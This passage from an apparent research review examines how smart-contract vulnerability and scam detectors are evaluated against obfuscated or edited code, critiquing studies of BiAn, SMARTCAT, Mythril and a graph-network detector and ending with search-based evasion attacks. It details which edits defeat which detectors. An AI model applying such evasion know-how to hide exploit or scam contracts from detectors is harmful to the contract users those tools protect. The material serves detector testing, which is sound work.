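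Obfuscation can increase gas use more, and BiAn raised estimated use by about 82% on average. Ethereum caps a transaction at 16,777,216 gas, so after an increase of that size, a function that previously needed more than about 9.2 million could not run. Attacks sometimes run out of gas even without an edit. In *Following Devils' Footprint*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) ran SMARTCAT, their rule-based detector for contracts that steal by distorting token prices, on two live blockchains. One of the attempted thefts it flagged ran out of gas because of repeated transfers.

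A reasonable rule is to compare the two versions with ample gas and report any increase in gas use separately. The tester should then repeat the comparison under realistic gas limits for any contract that reads its remaining gas or passes a fixed amount to another contract. Zhang, He and colleagues suggest that the extra cost makes attackers reluctant to obfuscate. This may be true of small thefts, but the largest successful theft that SMARTCAT flagged live took $521,000, and a higher fee would have made little difference to the profit.

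The *code-size limit* is about to change. Ethereum allows at most 24,576 bytes of deployed code and 49,152 bytes of initcode, the code an author sends to create a contract. *EIP-7954* (Rebuffo and Adams, 2025) proposes raising these limits to 65,536 and 131,072 bytes. The Ethereum client software teams on a developers' call in May agreed to the larger code size (*All Core Devs*, 2026). The Ethereum Improvement Proposals register lists the change for the Glamsterdam upgrade, which had not gone live by late August 2026. Limits also vary between chains and languages. A forum thread, *Implement an enhanced version of EIP-7954 on Arbitrum*, describes a planned limit of 96 KB for Rust contracts on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum.

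The size limit matters because many edits add code. A contract of 20,000 bytes has room for 4,576 more under the old limit and 45,536 more under the new one, about ten times as much. A detector's robust recall could therefore fall on the day of the upgrade, even if the detector and the attacker's skill stayed the same. A test report should state which limit the test used.

*Code that reads its own bytes* can behave differently after even a trivial edit. The EVM has instructions that copy a contract's code or return its hash. If a contract compares the hash of its own code with a stored one, any change to the bytecode will make the check fail. Another contract may also reject an address whose code hash isn't one it accepts. One common way of deploying a contract derives its address from the initcode, so editing the initcode changes the address. Testers can search for these instructions, but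 compilers also use the copying instruction for routine purposes, so finding it is only a reason to look more closely.

Solidity generally assigns variables to numbered *storage slots* in the order the source declares them. Swapping two declarations can therefore change the raw storage without changing what any function returns. For a stand-alone contract, the tester can accept such an edit if a fixed one-to-one mapping links the old slots to the new ones. This doesn't work behind a proxy, which keeps its storage when its logic contract is replaced. New logic that reads the owner's address from slot 1 might get a balance instead. Outside programs also read slots directly, as SMARTCAT does to find the logic contract behind a standard proxy.

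*Public function names* determine selectors, so renaming a public function breaks every caller that still uses the old selector. An attacker who is the only caller can switch to the new one, but callbacks are an exception because another contract calls them. In the $521,000 theft, the attacker took a flash loan, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction. The lender paid it out by calling a function named pancakeV3FlashCallback on the attack contract, so the attacker could not have renamed that function without losing the loan.

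The same problem arises with outgoing calls. Source code declares the functions of other contracts in an interface, and renaming a function there makes the contract send a selector that matches no function in the other contract. Renaming a public variable can also change a selector, because Solidity creates a function of the same name to read it.

### Preserving the contract or preserving the attack

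An exploit is a sequence of calls, so one that works on a contract also works on any equivalent contract, unless the result depends on gas or on reading the contract's code. A tester who permits only semantics-preserving edits therefore doesn't have to define the attack separately for each contract. Other researchers can use the same edits to test another detector and compare the results fairly easily.

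Attackers have no reason to limit themselves to edits that preserve what a contract does. SMARTCAT looks for thefts that happen within one transaction, and it missed two real attacks that used separate transactions for the deposit and the theft. Splitting an attack does not preserve semantics, because neither call does what the original call did. A test limited to equivalent code could not have found this weakness. Zhang, He and colleagues argue that attackers prefer a single transaction because the target's state might change between two transactions. That is plausible, but an attacker who knew about the detector might accept the risk.

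Which edits a test should allow depends on what the test is meant to show. If a seller claims that a detector of attack contracts withstands adaptive attackers, the test should allow attack-preserving edits, because nobody relies on the rest of such a contract's behaviour. For accidental flaws in honest code, equivalence is the better standard, because the developer wants the contract to keep working and the test checks whether the detector still finds the flaw in a different version of the same program. A planted flaw needs a rule between these two, since its author can change anything except the flaw and the behaviour that reviewers expect.

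An edit to a scam contract may need to preserve more than how the contract executes. For example, replacing every local name in a honeypot with a meaningless string leaves execution unchanged, but it may make the bait impossible for readers to find, in which case the scam no longer works.

Attack-preserving tests are harder to compare. One laboratory may count any profit as success while another requires the original amount, so an edit that cuts a theft from $100,000 to $5,000 is valid in one test and not in the other. It is also unclear when a heavily edited contract becomes a new one. A looser rule gives attackers more options, so a detector may score worse than one in another paper only because it was tested under a looser rule.

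Testers should run both tests where possible. The semantics-preserving rate is more useful for comparing detectors, and the attack-preserving rate is more directly relevant to security. Before starting, testers should define what counts as preserving the attack, for instance making at least 90% of the original profit, after fees, from the same starting state.

### One function, seven edits

The function below lets users withdraw money they have deposited. Assume that its developer uses version 0.7 of the Solidity compiler.

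```solidity
function withdraw(uint256 amount) public {
    // Pay out part of the caller's deposit
    uint256 held = balances[msg.sender];
    require(held >= amount, "Balance too low");
    (bool ok, ) = msg.sender.call{value: amount}("");
    require(ok, "Payment failed");
    balances[msg.sender] -= amount;
    totalPaid += amount;
}
```

The `withdraw` function contains a well-known flaw called reentrancy. The payment hands control to the caller before the function has lowered the caller's balance. If the caller is a contract, it can then call `withdraw` again and pass the balance check a second time with the same deposit.

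| Edit | Same behaviour? | Flaw still works? | Changes the input of a source-based detector? | Changes the input of a bytecode-based detector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the comment | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it strips comments | Only a hash at the end of the bytecode |
| Rename the local variable `held` | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it standardises names | Only a hash at the end of the bytecode |
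| Rename the public function `withdraw` | No: calls with the old selector fail | Yes, through the new selector | Yes, unless it standardises names | Yes, but opcode counts barely move |
| Swap the last two statements | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it ignores order | Usually the order of opcodes, less often the counts |
| Add code that can never run | Yes, apart from gas and size | Yes | Yes, unless it removes such code | Only if the compiler keeps the code |
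| Change the text "Balance too low" | No: failed calls return different data | Yes | Yes, unless it strips text | Yes, but opcode counts barely move |
| Turn on the compiler's optimiser | Yes, apart from gas and size | Yes | No | Yes, often a great deal |

By default, the compiler appends the hash in the first two rows to the bytecode, and this hash depends on the exact source text. The EVM never executes it, but a detector that reads raw bytes still processes it, and one that disassembles the entire bytecode will count the hash's bytes as opcodes. If adding a comment gets a contract past such a detector, the detector's developer should remove the hash before classification.

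Strict equivalence rightly excludes changes to error text, for example, because some callers read it. A test of attack-preserving edits should still allow these changes, because they do not affect the theft.

Moving the balance update above the payment changes what the contract does, because the order of these statements determines whether the balance has been updated when the caller calls back. This move is the standard repair for reentrancy. If the detector then stops flagging the contract, it is correct, and a tester would be wrong to record an evasion.

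Switching to version 0.8 of the compiler also stops the theft, although the function's text stays the same. In version 0.7, a subtraction that goes below zero wraps round to a huge number, whereas version 0.8 aborts the call. During the theft, the function subtracts the same withdrawal twice from a balance that covers it only once, so under version 0.8 the second subtraction fails and cancels everything. A test report should therefore give the compiler version and each option, because "changed compiler settings" is too vague.

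The optimiser deserves more attention than it usually gets, since a developer can turn it on with one setting. Grech, Lagouvardos and colleagues explain in *Elipmoc* (2022) that compilers optimise aggressively because every instruction costs money to execute. For example, compilers merge identical runs of instructions from different internal functions, which makes the program's structure hard to recover. Yang and colleagues count compiler optimisation among the causes of unintended obfuscation. A bytecode detector trained mostly on one setting may do worse on another, while a source-based detector would receive the same text under both.

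Of the seven edits, only the unreachable code and the optimiser are likely to change opcode counts much, so the other five are a poor test of an opcode-count detector. More elaborate detectors process the code further before classifying it. *SmartBugBert* (2025), for example, turns bytecode into optimised opcode sequences, builds a control-flow graph and isolates the fragments that may be vulnerable. Unreachable code can affect the result only if it remains after these steps. The simplest safeguard is to save the classifier's final input before and after each edit. If the two are identical, the tester should record that the edit did not change the input and exclude it from any count of edits the detector resisted.

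### How to check an edited contract

Testers can combine five kinds of check, listed here from weakest to strongest, though replaying an attack and comparing two programs test different things.

*Compilation* shows that the edited source is valid Solidity. It takes seconds and catches some mistakes, such as an edit that makes a function write to storage when its declaration forbids that. It doesn't catch a wrong name in an interface, because the compiler can't check the interface against the contract it describes. Compilation can't be used to check edits made directly to bytecode.

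*Deployment on a local fork* catches more problems. A fork is a private copy of a blockchain's state at a chosen block, where a tester can send transactions without affecting the public network. Deploying a contract there shows whether its constructor fails and, if the tester keeps the size limit switched on, whether the contract exceeds it. But deployment runs only the constructor, so a contract whose functions all fail would still pass.

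Zhang, He and colleagues used this check when they tested SMARTCAT on obfuscated code. Most attack contracts have no public source, so they built 20 examples by reconstructing source from bytecode and adapting published demonstrations of attacks. They obfuscated each example and deployed it on a fork that they reset between cases. SMARTCAT detected all 20. They don't describe rerunning the thefts after obfuscation, so the experiment shows that the edited contracts could be deployed, but not whether they could still carry out the thefts.

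Replaying the attack shows whether it still works after an edit. The tester forks the chain just before the original theft, deploys the edited contract, sends the attacker's transactions (with new selectors if the function names have changed) and compares the profit with the original. For a scam, the tester simulates a victim's deposit and then the operator's withdrawal. Yang and colleagues run their exploits on a local copy of Ethereum with no connection to the public network, which prevents a test from becoming a real theft. Schefold also uses execution tests in *The Deception Delta*.

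The unedited contract has to go through the same replay as a control, because attacks often fail for reasons unrelated to the edit. SMARTCAT identified 214 contracts that had already launched a price-manipulation attack. Of these, 40 had failed and 8 had worked without making a profit. The causes included too little money to move the price and changes in the blockchain's state. A successful replay shows that the attack works from one starting state. The attack may still fail from another, and the replay doesn't test functions that the attack doesn't use.

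*Differential testing* sends the same calls to the original and the edited contract from the same state, then compares all five parts of the result. The calls can come from recorded transactions, a random generator or someone who has read the code. Recorded calls reflect normal use, so they may miss rare errors. Random calls cover a wider range of inputs but rarely meet narrow conditions. If the edited contract behaves differently for just one caller, a random address has a 1 in 2^160 chance of matching that caller's. A planted flaw may depend on such a condition, so the tester should add the exploit to the test calls.

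People can help check an edit by reading both versions of the code, but this is slow. Li and colleagues marked each vulnerable line in the original C programs so that experts could trace it through the transformed code, but the manual check still took about half an hour per program.

*Symbolic equivalence checking* replaces the inputs with unknowns and uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical conditions, to look for an input that makes the two versions differ. Any such input is a concrete counterexample. If the solver shows that none exists, the tester has a proof, but only for the tool's model of the contract. These tools often limit how many times a loop can repeat and make assumptions about what other contracts do, and many leave out gas. The number of possible paths can also grow too quickly to explore, especially in large or obfuscated contracts. If the check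 times out, the tester should report the result as unresolved.

Another approach is to prove that an editing method preserves behavior, instead of checking each edited contract. Such a proof could save a great deal of testing. In *Smart Contract Defense Through Bytecode Rewriting*, Ayoade, Bauman and colleagues (2019) describe a tool that inserts protective code into Ethereum bytecode, and they use the proof assistant Coq to check a proof of what they call semantic transparency. But the inserted code is meant to stop exploits, so the property they proved presumably concerns legitimate use. Testing evasion would require a proof that the edits preserve the exploit too.

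The tester should use replay to decide whether an attack-preserving edit is valid, since differential testing will flag many differences that don't matter to the attacker. Semantics-preserving edits must also pass replay, but that is far from enough, so the tester also needs differential testing and, where the contract is small enough, a symbolic check.

### BiAn and BOSC

Researchers can use an obfuscator instead of writing their own edits. Zhang, He and colleagues identify two mature ones for Ethereum contracts, BiAn for source code and BOSC for bytecode, and both need careful checking.

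BiAn has three modes. *Layout obfuscation* deletes comments, scrambles the formatting and replaces names with hashes. *Data-flow obfuscation* turns local variables into stored ones, replaces constants with array look-ups, writes integers as sums, adds redundant terms to Boolean values, and gathers stored variables into a record. *Control-flow obfuscation* adds conditions whose outcome the author knows in advance but an analyser can't easily work out. It also flattens the program's branches, which makes the order of execution harder to follow.

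Compilation removes some of this obfuscation. In BiAn's published example, the number 100 becomes a look-up in an array whose first entry is 99 + 77 × 77 + 8 − 5936. The Solidity compiler does arithmetic on fixed numbers before it generates code, so the bytecode contains 100 again, but the look-up remains.

Turning local variables into stored ones is not semantics-preserving under the definition above, because it adds storage changes. It can also change what a contract does under reentrancy. All calls to a function share a stored variable instead of each having its own copy, so a second call made before the first has finished can overwrite a value that the first still needs. In the notes to *BiAn*'s public code, the developer xf97 says this option is off by default because it can cause compile errors.

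The renaming option has a more serious defect. Zhang, He and colleagues found that it also changes the definitions of external interfaces, so the contract calls other contracts with the wrong selectors. An attack contract that has to call an exchange or a lender would fail. In BiAn's published example, the obfuscated version renames all three of the original's external functions. It also moves three public variables into a record that isn't public, which removes the functions for reading them. A program written for the original contract could not use the obfuscated one.

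This is hard to reconcile with BiAn's evaluation. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had four developers compare 1,000 pairs of contracts, generally with 30 to 80 test cases each, and the developers reported that no functions had changed. They may have missed the defect because they called the renamed functions by their new names, or because the test contracts made few calls to other contracts. A differential test that sends the original calls, byte for byte, should find the defect quickly.

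Zhang, He and colleagues report that the control-flow mode in BiAn's public code does not work, and they say the maintainer has acknowledged this. In the notes, Xf97 leaves that mode to a collaborator. The BiAn paper evaluates control-flow obfuscation but links to a different repository, so its results may come from a version that users of the better-known repository don't have. Researchers who use BiAn should therefore name the repository, version and options.

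Zhang, He and colleagues tested SMARTCAT with the layout mode, the data-flow mode and both together. The layout mode deletes comments, scrambles formatting and renames local variables, which could hardly have affected SMARTCAT because it analyses bytecode. Its perfect score on that mode is therefore very weak evidence of robustness. The data-flow results are somewhat more informative. The public tool also can't process files that contain several contracts or cause compiler warnings, so the test set will lean towards small, tidy contracts unless the tester prepares the files first.

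BOSC doesn't need source code, but bytecode is harder to edit. Loops, conditions and internal calls work by jumping to numbered positions in the code, and inserting an instruction shifts everything after it. The compiler handles this for source edits, but BOSC has to correct every affected jump itself, including those whose destination the program computes as it runs.

*Bytecode Obfuscation for Smart Contracts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that BOSC's four techniques make decompilers fail more than 99% of the time while adding little gas use. Zhang, He and colleagues decided against using BOSC because it doesn't guarantee that the obfuscated contract will deploy. A decompiler can fail because the code is well disguised or broken, so the 99% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many obfuscated contracts still work.

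## Experiments with fixed edits

In the simplest test of a detector against edited contracts, the tester chooses the edits in advance, without adapting them to the detector's answers, then applies them to every contract and runs the detector again. Most published experiments of this kind test tools that follow hand-written rules, and far fewer test learned classifiers. The older experiments are still useful, partly because they show how a fixed-edit test can go wrong.

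### BiAn against rule-based tools

Zhang, Yu and colleagues evaluated BiAn, their source-code obfuscator, on 1,000 contracts, each with one of nine kinds of flaw. They applied all three of BiAn's modes and ran a set of analysers (the paper counts ten but names eleven) on the original and obfuscated versions. None of the analysers is a trained classifier, so the results show how much the edits disturb conventional program analysis.

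Recall on reentrancy fell by more than 50% for eight of the tools. Mythril, which explores a contract's possible executions using symbols in place of concrete inputs, lost more than half its recall on five kinds of flaw, and sometimes all of it. Precision changed less than recall did.

Some of this loss may not be evasion, because three of the tools, Oyente, HoneyBadger and Solhint, often stopped with errors on the obfuscated contracts. Unlike a clean verdict, a crash shows the user that the analysis failed. It helps an attacker only if the surrounding system lets through contracts that it can't analyse. A test should therefore count "flagged", "passed" and "failed to run" separately.

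It is also unclear how many of the flaws survived obfuscation. Besides the four developers' comparison, the researchers marked by hand where each flaw was afterwards, but they don't describe running an exploit. Their explanation of the reentrancy result adds to the doubt, because they say obfuscation reduced the number of unnamed functions, which the EVM runs when a call matches no other function. If such functions did disappear, the contracts' behaviour changed, and some apparent misses may have been correct answers.

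Zhang, Yu and colleagues also ran two decompilers, Vandal and Gigahorse, on the same 1,000 pairs:

| Decompiler | Contracts | Output with jumps missing | No output | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vandal | Original | 6.4% | 1.1% | 7.5% |
| Vandal | Obfuscated | 42.3% | 4.0% | 46.3% |
| Gigahorse | Original | 4.5% | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Gigahorse | Obfuscated | 44.7% | 0.7% | 45.4% |

Nearly all the additional failures are partial. A detector built on Gigahorse would still have received some output for 99.3% of the obfuscated contracts, though often with gaps in the control-flow graph. The gaps matter if they fall in the part of the program that the detector needs.

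### Why a later check found almost no effect

Yang and colleagues report a very different result in an appendix to *Insecurity Through Obscurity*, the paper that introduces their bytecode analyser SKANF. They took 67 vulnerable contracts from a public registry of contract weaknesses, applied BiAn's layout and data-flow modes, recompiled the contracts and ran Mythril, which still detected the flaws in 65. In the other two, Mythril found problems in the source code but not in the bytecode, which Yang and colleagues tentatively attribute to compiler optimisation.

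The paper's main text says that Mythril detected the vulnerabilities in all 67 contracts, but the right figure for a tool that has only the bytecode is 65 of 67, or 97%. The obfuscated contracts also triggered new warnings about failed assertions. If those warnings were false, obfuscation made Mythril less useful in a way that a test counting only missed flaws would not show.

The most likely reason for the disagreement is BiAn's control-flow mode, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues used but Yang and colleagues left out because the public version doesn't work. The mode adds branches, which should make contracts harder to analyze for a tool that follows paths. With all three modes on, the average number of paths in a contract rose by about 174%. Yang and colleagues also describe a real theft in which control-flow obfuscation kept Mythril from detecting the more serious of two flaws.

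Since little of the layout mode's work survives compilation, the appendix is mainly a test of data-flow obfuscation.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues instead attribute the fall in reentrancy detection more to the data-flow and layout modes than to control flow. But they do not report results for each mode separately, so this is a conjecture, and results in the appendix count against it, at least for Mythril.

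The samples may matter too. BiAn's test contracts averaged 494 lines, while the registry's contracts are meant to illustrate one weakness each and are probably shorter. A path-exploring tool can finish a short contract even after obfuscation has made it several times more complex, but it may run out of time on a long one. Running each mode separately on the same contracts, with the same version of Mythril and the same time limit, could settle the question. Until then, the appendix supports a conclusion about one tool and two modes, but not Yang and colleagues' broader statement that these modes do not interfere with existing analysis tools.

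### Small rewrites of planted flaws

Tran Manh and Vo (2024), in *Impact of Code Transformation on Detection of Smart Contract Vulnerabilities*, used smaller edits than BiAn's. They began with 272 short snippets of vulnerable code and applied seven kinds of transformation, such as renaming variables, swapping the two branches of an if statement or turning an if statement into a loop that runs once. This gave them 674 snippets. They inserted each snippet into ordinary contracts at every position where the result still compiled, then ran three rule-based tools. Slither looks for known patterns in a translated form of the source code, Mythril explores possible execution paths, and CrossFuzz runs the contract on many generated inputs.

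In the paper's results table, Slither missed none of the 1,343 reentrancy flaws before editing and 131 of 1,235 (10.6%) after the branches were swapped. Turning the if statement into a loop caused at most two misses. These figures conflict with the paper's text, which reports as its main finding that the share of missed flaws rises to as much as 100% and attributes that figure to Slither on reentrancy.

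The 100% figure is for a different flaw. Some contracts check permissions using `tx.origin`, the address that started the whole transaction, and an attacker can pass that check by tricking the owner into calling another contract. According to the paper, Slither caught all of these flaws in their original form but missed all 1,336 after Tran Manh and Vo copied the address into an ordinary variable before the check. This shows that a detection rule can depend on how a programmer happens to write the code.

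The large case counts in this study are misleading. When Tran Manh and Vo inserted each branch-swapped reentrancy piece at only one position, rather than at every possible one, they had 30 cases, and Slither missed three. The 1,235 cases are therefore probably about 30 pieces of code repeated about 40 times each, and three of those pieces could account for nearly all 131 misses. The evasion rate is about 10% either way, but it is much less certain if it is based on 30 distinct examples than on 1,235.

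The baseline results for the other two tools leave little room to measure the effect of the edits. Mythril missed about 84% of the reentrancy flaws before any edit and about 83% after the branch swap. It missed every `tx.origin` and overflow flaw before any edit, so its evasion rate for those two types is undefined. By contrast, Mythril did well on the obfuscated contracts in Yang and colleagues' appendix, which suggests that the choice of contracts and settings can matter more than the edits.

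The before-and-after comparisons also sometimes cover different sets of code, because each transformation applies only to some pieces. Slither missed 251 of the 1,381 timestamp flaws in the full original set and none of the 1,235 that remained after the branch swap. The swap may have made these flaws easier to find, or the pieces with missed flaws may have contained no suitable if statement and so been excluded. Comparing each edited piece with its own original would distinguish between these explanations.

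At least one of the transformations changes the contract's behaviour. It replaces a / b with 1 / (b / a), which is correct for fractions but not for Solidity's whole numbers. With a = 6 and b = 3, the original gives 2. The new version rounds 3 / 6 down to 0, then divides 1 by 0, which makes the call fail. Tran Manh and Vo checked that the edited contracts compiled, and they examined a random sample of the missed cases, but neither check would reliably catch this. The error affects only the overflow flaws. CrossFuzz missed all 495 overflow cases in the group that includes this rewrite, but some of those cases may no longer have contained the flaw.

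### SMARTCAT under two kinds of obfuscation

SMARTCAT, the detector of price-manipulation attacks, is newer than most of these tools but is also rule-based. In the test by Zhang, He and colleagues described earlier, it detected all 20 attack contracts both before obfuscation and after obfuscation with BiAn's layout mode, data-flow mode or both. Average analysis time rose only from 45.1 to 47.5 seconds.

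This result fits the pattern from Mythril. SMARTCAT uses Gigahorse to decompile bytecode, and Gigahorse failed at least partly on 45% of contracts when Zhang, Yu and colleagues used all three modes. When Zhang, He and colleagues left out the control-flow mode, the failures either did not appear or did not affect the calls that SMARTCAT looks for. They argue that data-flow obfuscation leaves those calls unchanged, since an attack contract has to borrow, swap and transfer tokens whatever its internal arithmetic looks like. That is a good reason to expect some robustness, but they acknowledge that complex obfuscation could make Gigahorse fail, and they didn't test the control-flow mode, which is the most likely to do so.

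The sample was also small and probably easy to detect. Some of the 20 contracts were reconstructions of attacks that SMARTCAT had already detected. On a wider set of unedited attack contracts, it caught 77 of 84. A detector that missed one in ten such contracts would still have about a 12% chance of catching all 20.

### Results and plans for learned detectors

The best models in *PhishingHook* count opcodes. In *ScamDetect*, De Rosa, Felber and Schiavoni (2025), who also worked on *PhishingHook*, identify obfuscation as a threat to this approach and name BOSC and BiAn as tools that could make opcode patterns unreliable. They propose to replace opcode counts with control-flow graphs and to classify these with graph neural networks, which learn from a set of nodes and the links between them. They allow six months for this work on Ethereum, followed by two years on other platforms.

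*ScamDetect* sets out a research plan and includes no test on obfuscated contracts. The accuracy of about 90% that it cites comes from *PhishingHook* and was measured on unedited code. *ScamDetect* suggests that graph-based classifiers may be more robust to superficial obfuscation. This is plausible for edits such as inserting instructions that do nothing, which change opcode counts but not the jumps between blocks. It is less plausible for control-flow obfuscation, which changes the graph itself. A fair comparison would run opcode-based and graph-based classifiers on the same edited contracts and include edits that target each.

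In *Pre-Model Representation Failures in GNN-Based Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection*, Hondi, Nwishienyi and colleagues (2026) cite a fall in accuracy from 93.8% to 88.3% on obfuscated code for GANS-MARL, a vulnerability detector that combines a graph network with reinforcement learning. They don't say which edits caused the fall, how many contracts the test used or how anyone checked them, so the figure is only a rough indication of how obfuscation affects the detector.

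The drop in accuracy of 5.5 percentage points means that the share of wrong verdicts nearly doubled, from 6.2% to 11.7%. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the detector missed more flaws or raised more false alarms. If 40% of the test contracts were vulnerable, recall fell by almost 14 points if every additional error was a missed flaw, and didn't fall at all if every additional error was a false alarm.

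### A detector with a list of variable names

Hondi and colleagues studied a different detector, GNNSCVulDetector, a 2020 model that has influenced many later ones. It turns Solidity source into a small graph of functions, variables and calls, then uses a graph neural network to predict whether the contract is vulnerable to reentrancy. The researchers rebuilt the original software environment and trained the model on 4,948 graphs. On 1,252 other graphs, it had a recall of about 86% and a false-positive rate of about 11%.

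Their most important discovery came from reading the code that builds the graphs. This code identifies the variables that matter by comparing them with a fixed list of 47 names (46 distinct, with one repeated), including `balances[msg.sender]` and `credit[msg.sender]`. The network doesn't receive the source code, so it can't recover anything this step leaves out.

To show the effect, Hondi and colleagues wrote four contracts with the same reentrancy flaw and different names for the stored balance:

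| Balance variable | Nodes | Edges | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| `balances[msg.sender]` | 5 | 3 | Normal |
| `userDeposits[msg.sender]` | 5 | 3 | One edge type differs |
| `ledger[owner]` | 3 | 1 | Information missing |
| `ledger[depositor]` | 3 | 1 | Includes a node that matches no variable |

This is a defect because programmers can choose almost any name, and it gives an attacker an obvious place to start. But the experiment only examines the graphs and doesn't report how the network classified them. A network might still flag a graph with three nodes, or might even have learned to associate such graphs with vulnerabilities. The last two contracts also change the expression inside the brackets, which goes beyond renaming, so a tester would need to confirm that it still refers to the caller's balance.

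Hondi and colleagues make a stronger claim about another pair of contracts. They started with SimpleDAO, a well-known example of reentrancy. They renamed the contract, its functions and its balance variable, and added a function with no useful effect. The original and edited versions produced byte-identical graphs. They call this "a concrete evasion attack" and say that the renaming alone bypasses detection.

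The original and edited versions of SimpleDAO produce the same graph, so the network gives both the same verdict, assuming, as usual, that it is deterministic. If it flagged the original, it also flags the edited version, and if it missed the original, there was nothing to evade, so this pair adds no evasions to the count. The experiment shows that the detector is invariant to these edits, which its developers should want because the two contracts are equally vulnerable. The invariance is partly luck, because the old and new variable names both happen to be on the list.

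If a vulnerable contract and a safe one produced identical graphs, the detector would misclassify one of them no matter how it was trained. An obvious pair to check is the original SimpleDAO and a repaired version with the balance update moved above the payment.

The paper contains one confirmed wrong verdict, in which the network classified a contract with a reentrancy flaw as safe. Hondi and colleagues wrote this minimal contract with a variable name from the list, to rule out the name as the cause. The resulting graph had a node for the outside caller but lacked the edge that should have linked it to the rest of the graph.

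This is a real miss, but not an evasion either, because the contract isn't an edited version of one the detector had caught. A detector with 86% recall misses about one vulnerable contract in seven anyway. Hondi and colleagues attribute the miss to the absent edge because the network flags EtherStore, a vulnerable contract whose graph has that edge. But EtherStore is in the training data, and the two contracts may differ in other ways. A matched control would be easy to make. They could add the missing edge to the contract's graph by hand and rerun the network, then do the reverse with EtherStore by removing the edge from its graph. If both predictions changed, the edge would be the cause.

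Hondi and colleagues say they verified the failures only in GNNSCVulDetector and don't know how often such failures occur in real contracts. The name list is reason enough to run a proper test. This would involve taking vulnerable contracts that the detector catches, renaming their variables to names that are not on the list, and counting how many contracts it then misses.

### A more systematic design

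The best model for such a test comes from outside smart contracts. In *When Does Wasm Malware Detection Fail?*, Kim, Oh and colleagues studied malicious programs in WebAssembly, a compiled format that web browsers can run. Most of their samples were cryptojackers, which use a visitor's computer to mine cryptocurrency without permission. Their framework, SWAMPED, applies 22 types of edit to these programs. Twelve change the program's instructions, and ten change other parts of the file, such as stored data or lists of functions.

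Kim and colleagues applied each of the 22 types of edit separately at ten intensities, from 10% to 100% of the places where it could go. They repeated each setting three times with different random positions, which produced 48,840 edited versions of 74 programs. They tested three detectors on 43 cryptojackers that all three had already caught, and three other detectors on the remaining 31 samples.

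Testing the edits separately lets us connect each failure with what the detector examines. MineSweeper counts instructions that are common in cryptography. None of the ten edits outside the code affected it, but changes to the instructions it counts did, often at an intensity below 20%. Minos converts the whole file into an image, so edits to stored data could fool it as well. Inserting instructions with no lasting effect hid every sample from Minos and from two other neural-network detectors, WasmGuard and AvastNet. WasmGuard's developers had trained it on adversarial examples. It resisted the edits outside the code, which were like those in its training, but not the edits to instructions.

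The intensity levels help to interpret the negative results. Two of the neural networks, MalConv and AvastNet, withstood every edit that replaced arithmetic or logical instructions with equivalent ones. Kim and colleagues found that these edits changed less than 7% of the file on average, so the networks may have withstood them because the input was almost the same as before, rather than because they had learned what the instructions do.

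The main experiment doesn't involve smart contracts, but a short additional test does. VetEOS looks for vulnerabilities in WebAssembly smart contracts, and its developers distribute it with 24 vulnerable examples. After Kim and colleagues inserted ineffective instructions into these examples at an intensity of 10%, VetEOS missed all 24. The sample is small, but the result is hard to dismiss because the tool's developers supplied the original examples.

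A version of SWAMPED for Ethereum contracts should keep most of this design but also check directly that edited programs behave as before. Kim and colleagues designed their edits to preserve behaviour and ran the edited programs to measure their speed, but they don't report comparing the outputs. The new version should also apply the same edits to harmless programs. All 74 of the original samples were malicious, so the experiment can't show whether the edits also cause false alarms. For a vulnerability detector, the harmless set should include repaired versions of the flawed contracts, because a detector that flags both versions after an edit hasn't recognised the flaw.

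### What a fixed list can establish

A fixed list of edits works best for diagnosis. Because every detector faces the same edits, a tester can compare detectors directly, and a failure under one edit shows the developer where to look for the cause.

If the detector is deterministic, trying every listed edit on every contract also gives the exact robust recall for the list, as long as the tester counts a contract as lost when *any* edit hides it. Suppose a detector catches 90 contracts and each of three edits hides 10 of them. The evasion rate is 11% if the edits all hide the same 10, and 33% if they hide 30 different contracts. These cases look the same when results are listed only by edit, so testers should publish the verdict for each contract under each edit.

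A detector's good result on a fixed list of edits is weak evidence that it can handle other edits. Developers can train on the listed edits, and the improvement may not carry over to others. When Kim and colleagues retrained MalConv on 1,000 samples with inserted instructions, it got better at detecting samples with that edit but worse at detecting samples with a different one.

Making the list longer helps only up to a point, because edits can be combined. With 22 types of edit at ten intensities, there are 220 ways to apply a single edit to a program and 23,100 ways to apply two of different types, before considering their order or position. For 74 programs, the pairs alone produce about 1.7 million versions. Testing all of them would take a lot of computation, and combinations of three or more soon become impossible to test exhaustively. An attacker can avoid testing every combination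 by using the detector's answers to choose which to try next.

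## Experiments with attackers who search for an evading edit

A search attack starts with a contract that the detector flags. It generates several permitted edits, discards any that stop the theft from working or remove the flaw, and runs the detector on the rest. It then keeps the most promising version and edits that one next. The attack repeats these steps until a working version scores below the alarm threshold or the budget runs out.

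Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a contract scores 0.92. Edit A lowers the score to 0.80, edit B to 0.88 and edit C to 0.90. A *greedy search* keeps A and builds on it. Trying 30 candidates at each of eight steps takes only 240 queries. But if B and C together would lower the score to 0.45, and neither helps once A is in place, the search misses that evasion. A *genetic search* keeps a population of versions, including some that aren't the best so far, and combines edits from different ones. It is more likely to find B and C together, but a population of 50 over 40 rounds takes 2,000 queries.

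*Gradient-guided search* uses the model's internals to compute a gradient, which shows how the score would respond to a small change in each part of the input. One calculation can therefore rank thousands of possible changes. These are changes to the detector's numerical input, so the attacker still has to find a contract edit that produces them.

| Search | Access it normally needs | Main weakness |
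|---|---|---|
| Random edits | Labels | Learns nothing from failed attempts |
| Greedy | Scores | Can get stuck |
| Genetic | Scores | Uses many queries |
| Gradient-guided | Full model | Fails on models without useful gradients, such as random forests |

Attackers with less access can adapt these methods. An attacker who sees only labels can estimate progress by, for example, comparing each version with code that the detector is known to pass. An attacker can also run any of these searches on a surrogate model and submit only the result. The search then uses no queries to the real detector, but the result evades that detector only if the two models share a weakness.

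The validity check matters more when the attacker searches for edits than when the edits are fixed. If the check passes an edit that accidentally removes the flaw, the detector may well give that version a low score, and the search will keep it. An error that affects 5% of all edits could therefore affect a much larger share of the reported evasions.

### SEASONED

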